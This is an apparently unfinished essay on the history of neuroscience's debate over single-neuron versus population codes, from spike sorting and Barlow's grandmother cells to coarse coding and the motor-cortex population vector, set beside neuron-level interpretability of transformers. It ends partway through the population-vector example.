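# Single neurons, population codes and the units of interpretability: neuroscience as a precedent for AI

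## What it means for a neuron to represent something

A human brain contains billions of neurons, cells that collect signals from other cells and send out signals of their own. An artificial neural network is a computer program that loosely imitates this arrangement, using many simple numerical units, also called neurons, with connections whose strengths change during training. Neither kind of network has labels showing what its neurons represent. A neuroscientist recording from the visual cortex (the region of the brain's surface that processes sight) and a computer scientist inspecting a language model both have a mass of fluctuating numbers and want to know which ones stand for a face, a word or the plural of a noun. In AI, this work is called interpretability.

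Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have argued over whether to look for meaning in single neurons or in patterns of activity across many of them. How much can researchers who now face the same choice in artificial networks learn from their experience?

### Spikes, firing rates and electrodes

Biological neurons signal mainly by spikes. A spike is an electrical pulse, about a thousandth of a second long, that runs along the cell's output fibre, the axon, to the places where it meets other cells. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, but their number and timing vary. Neuroscientists usually summarise them as a firing rate. A cell that produces 12 spikes in 0.3 seconds, for example, has a rate of 40 per second. A plot of that rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar of light, is the cell's tuning curve. The rate leaves out the timing of individual spikes, which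 may matter. Yuste (2015), in a history of the single-neuron view, points out that a cell's role could depend on the exact moment of its spikes, on synchrony with other cells, or even on its silence.

To record a single cell, an experimenter lowers an electrode, a very fine wire that is bare only at the tip, into the tissue. The tip usually sits between cells and picks up small voltage changes from every neuron nearby, so the experimenter has to work out afterwards which cell produced which spike. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the procedure. A filter keeps roughly the band from 300 to 3,000 hertz, which removes slower swings that come from the summed inputs of many cells. A threshold, typically three to five times the noise level, picks out candidate spikes. Software then cuts out two or three milliseconds of signal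 around each one and groups these snippets by shape, because a spike's shape at the tip depends on the cell's branching and position. The method can separate cells within about 50 micrometres of the tip, but beyond about 140 micrometres spikes can't be distinguished from the noise, and one electrode yields a few cells.

Errors in sorting spikes by cell can change what a neuron appears to represent. Neighbouring cells in the human hippocampus, a structure important for memory, can respond to unrelated concepts, so an experimenter who mistook two of them for one would seem to have found a cell with two meanings. Experimenters can also easily miss cells that seldom fire beside more active neighbours, as Rey and colleagues warn, and highly selective cells seldom fire. Yuste argues that neuroscientists came to think in terms of single neurons partly because their instruments recorded one neuron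 at a time. Researchers studying artificial networks don't face this limit, because they can read every activation exactly, on any input.

### What an artificial neuron computes

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, with weights 1 and −3 and b = 0, inputs of 2 and 1 give a total of −1, so the output is 0. Inputs of 2 and 0 give a total of 2, so the output is 2. The output h is the neuron's activation, the counterpart of a biological neuron's firing rate. Without a nonlinear φ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

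Convolutional networks, which process images, apply each set of weights to a small patch at every position in the image. Each set therefore produces a map of activations, and researchers usually count the map as one neuron that detects one pattern wherever it appears.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a different layout. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. If r is the stream, a the attention output and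 m the MLP output, then after layer i

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

A transformer's neurons are in the MLP. One matrix of weights turns the stream into a larger set of weighted sums, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers. The nonlinearity acts on each sum to give one neuron's activation, and a second matrix brings the result back to the stream's size. Some newer models, including Meta's Llama 3, also multiply each activation by another weighted sum, still one neuron at a time. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has numbers. Each number in the stream therefore combines many contributions.

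The word "neuron" has caused some confusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier attempts to trace computations through language models used the MLP's outputs, after the final matrix, as the baseline for other units. Those outputs are already mixtures of neurons.

### Axes, directions and the privileged basis

Suppose a layer has just two neurons, with activations 3 and 4 on some input. These are the coordinates of a point on a plane with one axis per neuron. Likewise, the activations of N neurons, or the firing rates of N brain cells, give a point in N-dimensional space. Asking what one neuron represents means asking about position along one axis, but we can measure position along any other line through the origin just as easily. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the point (3, 4) has a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.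 If this score tracked how formal a text is, the layer would represent formality, though neither neuron would do so alone. The score is a weighted sum, so a neuron in the next layer can compute it in one step. There are far more lines than axes, so a layer might represent more concepts than it has neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

In theory, the axes of the residual stream are an arbitrary choice of coordinates. We can multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by a rotation, and every matrix that takes input from it by the reverse rotation. The rotations cancel, so the network computes the same function as before with different numbers in its stream.

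Rotating an MLP's activations before the nonlinearity and reversing the rotation afterwards can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the point is first rotated by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the reverse rotation gives (1, −1) instead. The neurons' axes are therefore special, and interpretability researchers call them a privileged basis. A similar argument applies to brains, since each cell has its own threshold for firing and can pass on only its own spikes.

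Neurons can form a privileged basis without being individually meaningful. Elhage and colleagues expected the nonlinearity to encourage concepts to line up with neurons, but they found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons in language models. The exceptions were some neurons very early in the network that respond to clusters of similar short phrases.

The residual stream does not behave quite as the theory predicts either. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million weights and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which should be 3 if concepts point in random directions. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation. They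 ruled out rounding errors and the network's normalisation step as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. Models trained with rotations built in performed just as well, so the favoured axes look like a side effect of training. In any case, extreme values on a coordinate are not evidence that it represents a concept.

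### Local, sparse and dense codes

A neuron is selective if it responds to few things, and invariant if it responds to the same thing in its many appearances. A unit that responds to one photograph of a bicycle and nothing else is selective but not invariant. A unit that responds equally to every bicycle, dog and chair is invariant but not very selective. Some cells are both selective and invariant. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) cites one in the human entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer voice speaking it, but to none of the other pictures, texts or sounds in the test. No experiment can test every stimulus, and *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) notes that a cell that looks narrowly tuned may also respond to something it was never shown. Experimenters also move on from cells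 whose preferred stimulus they cannot find, so they miss the most selective ones.

A whole population can likewise be described by how many of its neurons are active for each item. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes a range from local to dense codes, with sparse codes in between. In a local code, each item has its own neuron or few neurons, which are active for no other item, just as each letter on a keyboard has its own key. In a dense code, about half the neurons are active for any item, as in the binary strings computers use to store letters. In a sparse code, each item activates a different small subset of the neurons.

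A group of 100 neurons, each either on or off, can represent 100 items if exactly one is active at a time. If exactly five are active, the number is (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / 120 = 75,287,520. If any pattern is allowed, the number is 2¹⁰⁰.

| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons per item | 1 | 5 | any number, 50 on average |
| Distinct items | 100 | 75,287,520 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |
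| Active neurons that two random items share, on average | 0 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Items the code can hold at once | many | several | one |

Most of the dense code's capacity is useless to an animal. Forty on/off neurons already have about 1.1 trillion patterns, over 400 for every second of an eighty-year life. This extra capacity comes with interference. If learning strengthens the connections from an item's active neurons to some response, every other item that uses those neurons acquires part of the response too. In the dense code, two items share half their active neurons on average. With five neurons active out of 100, about 77% of pairs share none. A local code has no interference, but nothing learned about one item carries over to a similar one.

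Denser codes tolerate damage better. In a strictly local code, losing one neuron deletes an item. Duplicating neurons reduces this risk. Földiák calculates that two units, each 99% reliable and failing independently, are together 99.99% reliable. In a sparse code where five of 100 neurons are active for each item, losing one active neuron leaves four, which is enough to identify the item as long as the network uses only a small part of the 75 million possible patterns. Two dense patterns across 100 neurons differ in about 50 places, so a few failures hardly matter.

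A local code is the easiest to read out, because the receiving cell needs only one connection from one neuron. Reading a dense code requires input from the whole population, and Foldiak and Endres argue that a single cell cannot manage this beyond a few thousand neurons. A single weighted sum may also be unable to compute the right response, in which case the receiver needs several layers. A single layer is more likely to suffice when the patterns are sparse. Foldiak and Endres conclude that sparse coding is a favourable compromise. This is an argument about good design, and recordings are needed to establish whether brains use sparse codes.

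The number of active neurons doesn't determine what each one represents. A code that assigns five random neurons to each item is as sparse as one that uses five neurons to mark five of the item's features, but Földiák stresses that only the feature code gives similar items similar patterns. Roy makes a related point using James McClelland and David Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, which has units for strokes, letters and words. Each word involves several letter units and each letter unit contributes to many words, which meets the textbook definition of a distributed code for words. But each of these units clearly stands for one letter, so they are also a local code for letters.

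Roy concludes that a neuron counts as local whenever its activity has meaning by itself. The critics he answers require it to respond to only one class of thing. Roy's test is easy to pass, since any cell tuned to edges at a certain angle passes it, but it is almost impossible to show with a finite set of stimuli that a neuron passes the critics' test. Two researchers could therefore agree on every recording and still disagree about whether the brain uses local codes.

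### The neuron as anatomical, functional and explanatory unit

The phrase "neuron doctrine" covers several claims that need different evidence. The oldest is the anatomical claim that nerve cells are separate. In 1873 Camillo Golgi invented a stain that made whole nerve cells visible, and he believed their axons merged into one continuous network. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and reported in 1888 that axons end freely (García-Lorenzo, Herreras and DeFelipe, 2025, *Cajal's legacy in the digital era*). In his Nobel lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons* (1906), he placed nerve cells "in contiguity but not in continuity". He pointed to the baskets and nests that fibres form around other cells, which would make no sense if the cells had fused. Electron microscopes settled the dispute decades later by showing the gaps between cells.

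The functional claim is that the individual neuron is also the unit that carries out the nervous system's functions. Yuste traces this claim to the physiologist Charles Sherrington. Anatomy cannot establish it, because physically separate parts may work only together, as the stones of an arch do. A cell's response to a stimulus also does not prove that the cell's function is to signal that stimulus. Interventions are better evidence, and Yuste cites experiments in which stimulating a handful of cells, or even one, changed an animal's behaviour.

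The explanatory claim is about what an observer needs to know to understand the brain. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuron doctrine* (2017) states a strong form of it, that understanding the activity of neurons is enough. Horace Barlow's 1972 thesis that single, highly selective neurons explain perception is a claim of this kind. Such a claim could be false even if each cell had its own job, because the shortest accurate account of what an animal sees or does might still be about populations.

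The anatomical claim is true of artificial networks because programmers build them out of neurons. The functional claim has some support, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The explanatory claim remains open, because the concept of interest may lie along a direction that involves thousands of neurons.

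## Barlow's neuron doctrine and the grandmother cell, 1953 to the 1980s

In 1972 Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, argued that single cells explain perception. He had been recording from such cells for about twenty years, and he and others had found some in frogs, rabbits, cats and monkeys that responded to surprisingly specific stimuli. His argument was largely an extrapolation from those cells to the many that nobody had yet recorded.

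### Recordings from frogs, rabbits, cats and monkeys

Barlow's 1953 experiments were on ganglion cells in the frog's retina, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell has a receptive field, the patch of retina where light can affect its firing. Some cells were especially sensitive to a small object moving inside this patch. Barlow remarked that these cells could serve the frog as "fly detectors", as Mollon recounts in *Neural Analysis* (1977).

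Six years later Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attached electrodes to a frog's optic nerve and placed an aluminium hemisphere around its eye. They slid small objects across the inside of the hemisphere by moving a large magnet over the outside. They sorted the ganglion cells into five classes, each of which responded to a different pattern in space and time. The cells they called bug detectors fired when a small dark object entered the receptive field, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. Much of the analysis that physiologists had expected to find in the brain took place in the eye.

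Other physiologists were slow to accept this. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalls that at first neither he nor Keffer Hartline, who had worked on the same kind of cell, believed much of it. Hartline was particularly surprised that some cells responded to movement in one direction and not the other. Barlow then remembered some "funny" results of his own. He had once tested whether the frog's cells respond only to movement in the direction that makes the animal's eyes follow. They didn't, so he dropped the hypothesis and paid little attention to a few cells that seemed to prefer some other direction. In 1963 he found rabbit cells that clearly preferred one direction. They kept that preference when the experimenters changed the brightness of the background or even replaced a light spot with a dark one.

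David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats, and later monkeys, while showing them slits, bars and edges. Mollon describes the types of cell they distinguished. A simple cell responded best to a bar at one angle and in one position. A complex cell also needed a bar at a particular angle, but the bar could be anywhere in the cell's larger receptive field. One such field was three degrees of visual angle across, and a rectangle of light that filled half of it had no effect. Hypercomplex cells had further requirements. Some stopped responding if the bar was too long, and others responded to a narrow tongue of light at either of two angles 90 degrees apart.

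Hubel and Wiesel suggested that cells of each type get their properties by summing signals from selected cells at the previous level. Barlow explains that this summation can perform two logical operations. A cell that fires only when all its inputs are active computes something like AND, and responds to a whole bar but poorly to part of one. A cell that fires when any one input is active computes OR, so if its inputs are detectors of vertical bars at many positions, it will respond to a vertical bar at any of them. Because AND makes cells more selective and OR makes them more invariant, a long enough series of these steps might lead from edges to faces.

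Barlow and W. R. Levick proposed a veto as well. In the rabbit's retina, they suggested, inhibitory cells carry a signal sideways in the direction of movement that the ganglion cell does not respond to. When a spot moves that way, the inhibition reaches each point ahead of it and blocks the response. When the spot moves the other way, the inhibition only reaches places it has already left. Barlow wrote the general rule for one level of processing roughly as

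fires = (a₁ or a₂ or a₃ …) and not (b₁ or b₂ or b₃ …)

where the a's excite the cell and the b's veto it. He conceded that the rule treats firing as all or nothing, which it isn't. The neat hierarchy did not last long either. By 1977 Mollon considered the model that Hubel and Wiesel's classification had inspired untenable, although physiologists still used the classification itself.

Charles Gross and colleagues, also at MIT, reported between 1969 and 1972 that some cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region far along the visual pathway, fired selectively to hands and faces. They found a hand cell by accident. It had not responded to any light stimulus, but it fired vigorously when someone waved a hand in front of the screen. The group spent twelve hours testing paper cut-outs on the cell and found that it responded more strongly the more a cut-out resembled the shadow of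 a monkey's hand.

Other laboratories began to replicate the finding of face cells about ten years later. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, notes that most of these cells do not identify individuals. Even the most selective usually respond to several faces, though more weakly to some than to others, and different cells are sensitive to different aspects of a face. Physiologists also found few comparable cells for fruit, branches or other things that matter to monkeys. Gross's explanation is that monkeys particularly need to tell faces apart, and that faces resemble one another more than other things do.

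### Barlow's five dogmas

Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* contains five propositions, which he called dogmas while admitting that they were speculative. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints them all.

The first concerns the level of explanation. Barlow argued that to understand what the nervous system does, we have to study interactions between cells, rather than anything larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on how these interactions are organised. In a longer version, he claimed that describing the activity a single cell passes on to other cells, and its response to what they pass to it, gives "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". A supporter of population codes could accept much of this, since populations consist of interacting cells. The disagreement is mainly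 over how many cells are active at once and what each of them represents.

Barlow's second dogma is that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. The idea grew out of earlier work on redundancy. An input is redundant if we can predict part of it from the rest, as when neighbouring points in a picture have nearly the same brightness. Barlow (1961) considered three accounts of what the relay stations on sensory pathways do. They might detect "passwords" with a special meaning for the animal, as a fly detector does. They might filter the input according to the needs of other parts of the nervous system. Or they might recode it to remove redundancy, which he discussed at greatest length. For example, a single cell that signals an edge can replace many cells that signal the brightness of each point along it. The 1972 version minimizes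 the number of cells active at any moment, but the total number of cells can be very large.

The third dogma is about where selectivity comes from. Barlow called the pattern that makes a cell fire its trigger feature. He proposed that both experience and development match trigger features to redundant patterns, whose parts occur together more often than they would by chance. Eyes, noses and mouths regularly appear together, so a cell for the whole combination reduces neural activity whenever a face appears. The psychologist David Rose later said he liked the term "grandmother cell" because people have different grandmothers, so the wiring of such a cell could not be innate.

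According to the fourth dogma, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons. Each stands for a pattern of events in the world about as complex as those that a word symbolises. The comparison with words is important because we can combine a few dozen of them to describe a scene that nobody has described before.

The fifth dogma is that a high firing rate means high certainty that the trigger feature is present. Barlow had already argued for this in 1969, using the example of someone who comes home in the dark to a swing door that may be open or closed. To decide whether to put out a hand, this person needs to combine what the eyes receive with how often the door is closed and how much it hurts to walk into it. The eyes can best contribute the probability of receiving this pattern of light if the door is closed.

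A cell that detects an increase in light could work like a statistical test. It would fire in proportion to −log p, where p is the probability of receiving at least that much light by chance if nothing had changed. Suppose the cell's receptors normally absorb 10 quanta in a given period and now absorb 20. Then p is about 0.0035 and −log₁₀ p is about 2.5. If they normally absorb 100 and now absorb 110, the increase is again 10 quanta, but p is about 0.17 and −log₁₀ p is only about 0.8. Barlow and Levick found that ganglion cells in the cat's retina behaved somewhat like this, though their responses levelled off at around 100 impulses per second.

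### Pontifical, grandmother, gnostic and cardinal cells

The idea that many signals converge on one all-important cell is much older than these recordings. In 1890 the psychologist William James wrote of a "central or pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached and which all the other cells influence. In 1940 Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". Barlow's position was between the two. He called his high-level neurons cardinal cells, because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. A pontifical cell would have to represent everything a person perceives at a given moment, whereas a cardinal cell represents one component, and a perception requires several.

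The grandmother cell started as a joke that Lettvin told an MIT class around 1969. In the story, his fictional second cousin Akakhi Akakhievitch, a neurosurgeon in the Urals, found some 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, whether stuffed or alive, upside down or in caricature. He removed all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterward Portnoy remembered the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who had cooked them. He still knew what a mother was, but didn't know that he had one. Akakhievitch then studied grandmother cells.

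Many later critics attacked the idea of one cell per concept, but the surgeon in Lettvin's story had to remove thousands of cells. The story is also inconsistent about what the cells represent, since they responded to any mother, but Portnoy lost only the concept of his own mother when they were removed.

Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had made a serious proposal of the same kind in 1967. Konorski observed that people see faces, animals and objects, and do not normally notice the lines and corners that excited the cells recorded so far. He therefore extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy upwards to "gnostic units", each of which represents a unitary perception. He also noted that monkeys with lesions of the inferior temporal cortex have trouble telling objects apart by sight, and that some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognise one kind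 of thing, such as faces. Konorski inferred that gnostic units for each category lie together in a "gnostic field", and he drew a map with separate fields for categories including faces, small objects that can be handled, spatial relations and voices.

Gross considers gnostic units virtually identical to grandmother cells, and says that his group's familiarity with the idea probably helped it to notice the hand and face cells. Barwich (2019) disagrees in *The Value of Failure in Science*, arguing that the grandmother cell belongs to a strictly hierarchical theory, in which simple signals converge on cells for ever more complex things, whereas Konorski's units have more in common with recent theories of learned association. Her view is hard to reconcile with the fact that Konorski reached his conclusion by extending a hierarchy. A clearer difference between gnostic units and grandmother cells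 is that Konorski made predictions about anatomy. If he was right, damage to a gnostic field should impair recognition of one category and spare others, and physiologists should find cells for faces in roughly the places he marked. Gross judges many of these predictions correct. Their success supports the existence of specialised regions, but a region for faces could still use a population code to distinguish one face from another.

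| Proposal | What one cell represents | Cells involved in a perception |
|---|---|---|
| Pontifical cell (James) | everything perceived at that moment | one |
| Grandmother cell (Lettvin's story) | one person or thing, in any appearance | thousands with the same response |
| Gnostic unit (Konorski) | one unitary perception, such as a face | several with the same response |
| Cardinal cell (Barlow) | one component, about as complex as a word | a small number with different responses |
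| Million-fold democracy (Sherrington) | very little by itself | a very large number |

### Objections and Barlow's answers

Barlow's cardinal cells avoid the familiar objection that the brain would run out of cells. The objection is strong against a cell for every scene, because five objects chosen from a thousand familiar kinds can make more than 8 trillion combinations, and a human brain has fewer than 100 billion neurons. With cardinal cells, a thousand cells are enough for a thousand kinds of object, and five of them can be active together. Each object also looks different from every angle, but a cell that computes OR over several views will respond to all of them.

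When cells represent a scene in combination, it can be unclear which features belong together. If cells for red, green, square and circle are all active, the cause could be a red square and a green circle, or a green square and a red circle. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and Barwich counts it among the problems with the whole framework to which the grandmother cell belonged. Giving each pairing its own cell would remove the ambiguity, but the number of cells would start to multiply again. The comparison with words doesn't solve the problem, because sentences have grammar to show which adjective goes with which noun, and Barlow's dogmas contain nothing equivalent.

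Critics also asked what happens when a cell dies. The usual reply is that there are duplicates, as in Lettvin's story, and neither Konorski nor Barlow proposed a single cell per concept. *Grandmother cells* (2016) argues against the grandmother cell idea because there are no reported cases of a person losing only the ability to recognise one highly familiar object. But if the duplicates are scattered among cells for other things, no stroke or injury would remove them alone. The lack of such cases therefore counts mainly against a version in which all the cells for one object lie together.

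Duplicate cells do not help with generalisation, the ability to respond sensibly when the input changes. Rolls, Treves and Tovee count generalisation among the advantages of distributed codes. A cell that fires only for your grandmother does not fire when you see her sister, and nothing in the code shows that the two women look alike. Someone you have never met would have no cell.

Barlow made much the same criticism of grandmother cells in 1972. He argued that a perception has many dimensions and that one cell cannot represent them. Even if a cell responded to every view of grandmother's face, it could not indicate what her face has in common with others, where she is, or what is around her. With cardinal cells, two similar faces would share some of their active cells, and a new face would activate a new combination of existing cells. This answers the objection but brings Barlow closer to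 his opponents, because the identity of a face then depends on which cells are active together. He keeps only two parts of the single-neuron view, that each cell in the combination has its own meaning and that few cells are active at once.

Recordings from cats challenged that remaining claim. In *Neural Representation of Simple Visual Stimuli*, Hoeppner (1971) varied the orientation and illumination of a simple pattern of light and dark while recording from cells in the visual cortex. Different stimuli could produce the same response in a cell. Hoeppner concluded that knowing which cells are responding is not enough to identify a stimulus, and suggested that the relative activity of several neurons represents it. Barlow could reply that a moderate response means moderate certainty that the trigger feature is present, whether the cause is a faint bar at the right angle or a bright one at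 the wrong angle. But animals can tell these two cases apart, so later stages must be comparing the responses of different cells. Hoeppner's conclusion therefore seems right for cells in the early visual cortex, but the recordings provide little evidence about the high-level cells that Barlow thought correspond to perception.

David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT, objected instead that describing the activity of cells would not be enough for understanding. In an imaginary conversation at the end of his book *Vision* (1982), he agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells are doing, so their activity is the final correlate of perception. But he argued that we also need what he called a computational theory, an account of what the system computes and why. For instance, a complete record of every switch in a pocket calculator would not explain the machine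 to someone who had never heard of addition. Similarly, if someone found a grandmother cell, he wrote, we would know that it existed, but not why, or how the brain could construct it from the cells already known.

Marr's complaint challenges Barlow's first dogma, but it doesn't support population codes, because a list of a million neurons' firing rates is no closer to a computational theory than a list for one neuron. Marr also thought the search for meaningful cells had stalled. He wrote that the 1970s had produced no discoveries as dramatic as those of the 1950s and 1960s, and that nobody had recorded new and clear high-level correlates of perception. That judgment was harsh on Gross's group, which had reported face cells, though other laboratories had barely begun to replicate them when Marr was writing.

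### An idea that nobody refuted

Hubel and Wiesel doubted that grandmother cells exist, although their hierarchy had done much to make the idea plausible. In a passage that Barwich quotes, they also admitted that they had "no good alternative to offer". Barwich thinks that this lack of alternatives helped to keep the idea alive. The grandmother cell was also a memorable way to picture three findings that had some support: cells respond selectively, cells with similar preferences often lie together, and selectivity tends to increase along the visual pathway. None of these findings implies that a cell exists for each familiar person.

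According to Barwich, the idea faded because it was too vague to test, not because any experiment disproved it. Its supporters never settled whether a grandmother cell should respond only to sight or also to a voice or a smell. They didn't explain how it would recognise someone after decades of absence, and they often failed to distinguish a cell for *my* grandmother from a cell for grandmothers in general. The term described a kind of response but not a mechanism that could produce it. Barwich therefore treats the grandmother cell as a failure, meaning an idea whose hidden assumptions are worth exposing so that researchers can look for alternatives. She does not rule out that someone may find such a cell, but she objects to rescuing the idea by adjusting its definition to fit each new observation, and suggests that recent defences, including Roy's, depend on doing so.

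Her criticism applies less to Barlow's doctrine, because parts of the doctrine are specific enough to test. Experimenters can estimate what fraction of neurons is active at once, change an animal's early experience to see whether trigger features change with it, and compare firing rates with the strength of the evidence for a stimulus. The claim that a cell represents something about as complex as a word is vaguer, and almost any selective response could satisfy it, since "edge", "face" and "grandmother" are all words.

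Barlow never gave up the doctrine, but he changed his mind about the grandmother cell. Few people knew where the name came from until 1995, when Barlow published a letter in which Lettvin retold the story. In 2009 Barlow called the term "flippant, incomplete, and not quite accurate" but kept using it because people understood it. He now claimed that physiologists could record from grandmother cells and study them reliably. By then researchers had reported cells in the human brain that respond to individual people. Barlow had also partly changed what he meant by the term. In 1972 he had used it for a cell that represents a whole perception alone, and he had always rejected the idea that single cells do this.

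## Distributed and sparse codes in the 1980s and 1990s

Even Barlow thought that a perception involves several cells, though he assumed that each has its own meaning. During the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists built network models that dropped this assumption, and physiologists found broadly tuned cells in a part of the monkey brain that controls the arm. In the 1990s, other researchers returned to Barlow's preference for few active cells and turned it into a formula that a computer could minimise.

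### Coarse coding

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) collected much of the modelling work in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), the chapter that sets out the central idea, defines a distributed representation as one in which each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things.

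Suppose a network of this kind learns that chimpanzees like onions. The patterns for all apes share one part, and each ape's pattern also has a distinctive part. Learning changes the connections from both parts of the chimpanzee pattern, so the gorilla pattern now produces some of the same response. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, this undoes the change to the connections from the shared part but not to those from the part specific to chimpanzees.

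A local scheme does not generalise in this way, and it also needs a spare unit with the right connections for each new concept. Hinton and colleagues consider a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. The chance that at least one unit is connected to a particular six others is one in a million.

Suppose that units which are either on or off represent the position of a dot in a large square. Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by the number of different patterns of activity the units produce as the dot moves straight across. One method divides the square into smaller squares and gives each its own unit. A hundred units make a 10-by-10 grid, so the moving dot produces 10 patterns. In k dimensions, the number of patterns grows only as the kth root of the number of units, so a million units in six dimensions would give just 10 patterns.

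Coarse coding instead gives each unit a large circular zone, and scatters the zones at random so that they overlap. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. If there are a hundred zones, each with a radius one fifth of the square's width, a line across the square meets about 40 of them and crosses about 80 edges (ignoring what happens at the sides of the square). The dot therefore produces about 80 patterns instead of 10, although each unit alone gives only a vague idea of where it is. In general, for n zones of radius r in k dimensions,

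accuracy ∝ n × r^(k−1)

because a line meets every zone whose centre lies within a distance r of it, and the space within that distance is a tube whose cross-section has k − 1 dimensions. It takes six numbers to describe a short edge in three-dimensional space, so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. Physiologists had often interpreted large receptive fields in the visual cortex as a step towards recognising things in any position. Hinton and colleagues suggest that these fields might instead serve to locate a feature precisely.

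Coarse coding fails when features are crowded. If several dots fall in the same zones, many arrangements of dots produce the same pattern of activity. The zones should therefore be about as wide as the usual distance between dots present together. The argument for broad tuning thus assumes that the features to be represented are sparse.

Coarse coding also limits what the next stage can do. Neighbouring dots activate mostly the same units, so they tend to have similar effects. This is usually fine for positions in space, but similar words can need very different responses. Suppose that *wig* and *leg* are words, *weg* and *lig* are not, and there is one unit for each letter in each position. No weighted sum of these units can separate the words from the non-words, because *wig* and *leg* together use the same letter units as *weg* and *lig*, so the two pairs have the same total score. The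 network then needs some units that respond to combinations of letters, which makes the code more selective again.

### Concepts as patterns

Hinton and colleagues thought of each unit as representing a "microfeature", so a unit could have a meaning without representing a whole concept. They also admitted that the border between distributed and local codes is hard to draw. If a network has one unit per concept, and activity spreads from that unit to the units for similar concepts, each concept still activates many units. The main difference is that a designer can attach a name to the dedicated unit.

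Paul Smolensky separated units from concepts more sharply, arguing in his chapter of the second volume, *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, that concepts need not line up with single units. His *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) likewise treats a concept as a pattern over many units, each finer-grained than the concept. In a later paper, Smolensky called the elements of such a network "individually meaningless but collectively meaningful" and argued that the network's computations operate on units, while only patterns have meanings. If so, Barlow's first dogma is wrong, because a complete description of how the cells interact could still leave out what the system is thinking about.

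This view suits networks that learn from examples. Smolensky points out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that people training a network specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not the values of the hidden units in between. Training might still produce hidden units that each track one recognisable thing, but we can find out only by inspecting the trained network.

### The population vector

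Georgopoulos (1986), working with Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner, recorded from single cells in the motor cortex, a region involved in controlling movement, while rhesus monkeys reached for lighted buttons. Each reach started at a central button and ended at one of eight others, all 12.5 centimetres away but in different directions. Of the 282 cells, 224 fitted a simple rule:

d = b + k cos θ

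Here d is the firing rate, θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's baseline and k is the strength of its tuning. In one cell b was 17.4 spikes per second and k was 17.3, so the fitted rate ranged from almost zero to about 35. A movement 30 degrees away from this cell's preferred direction lowered the rate by only about 2 spikes per second.

The experimenters saw no cell that changed its rate for only one or two neighbouring directions. But eight directions are a coarse sample of three-dimensional space, so a very sharply tuned cell whose preferred direction fell between the buttons could have been counted among the 41 cells that showed no significant effect of direction.

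To recover the direction of a movement, Georgopoulos gave each cell an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate, d − b. If the change was negative, the arrow pointed the opposite way. The sum of all the arrows is the population vector.

For example, suppose an arm moves on a flat surface at 30 degrees, and four cells prefer movements at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with b = 20 and k = 10.

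| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.66 | +8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° | 25.00 | +5.00 | (0, 5) |
| 180° | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 270° | 15.00 | −5.00 | (0, 5) |
| Sum | | | (17.32, 10) |

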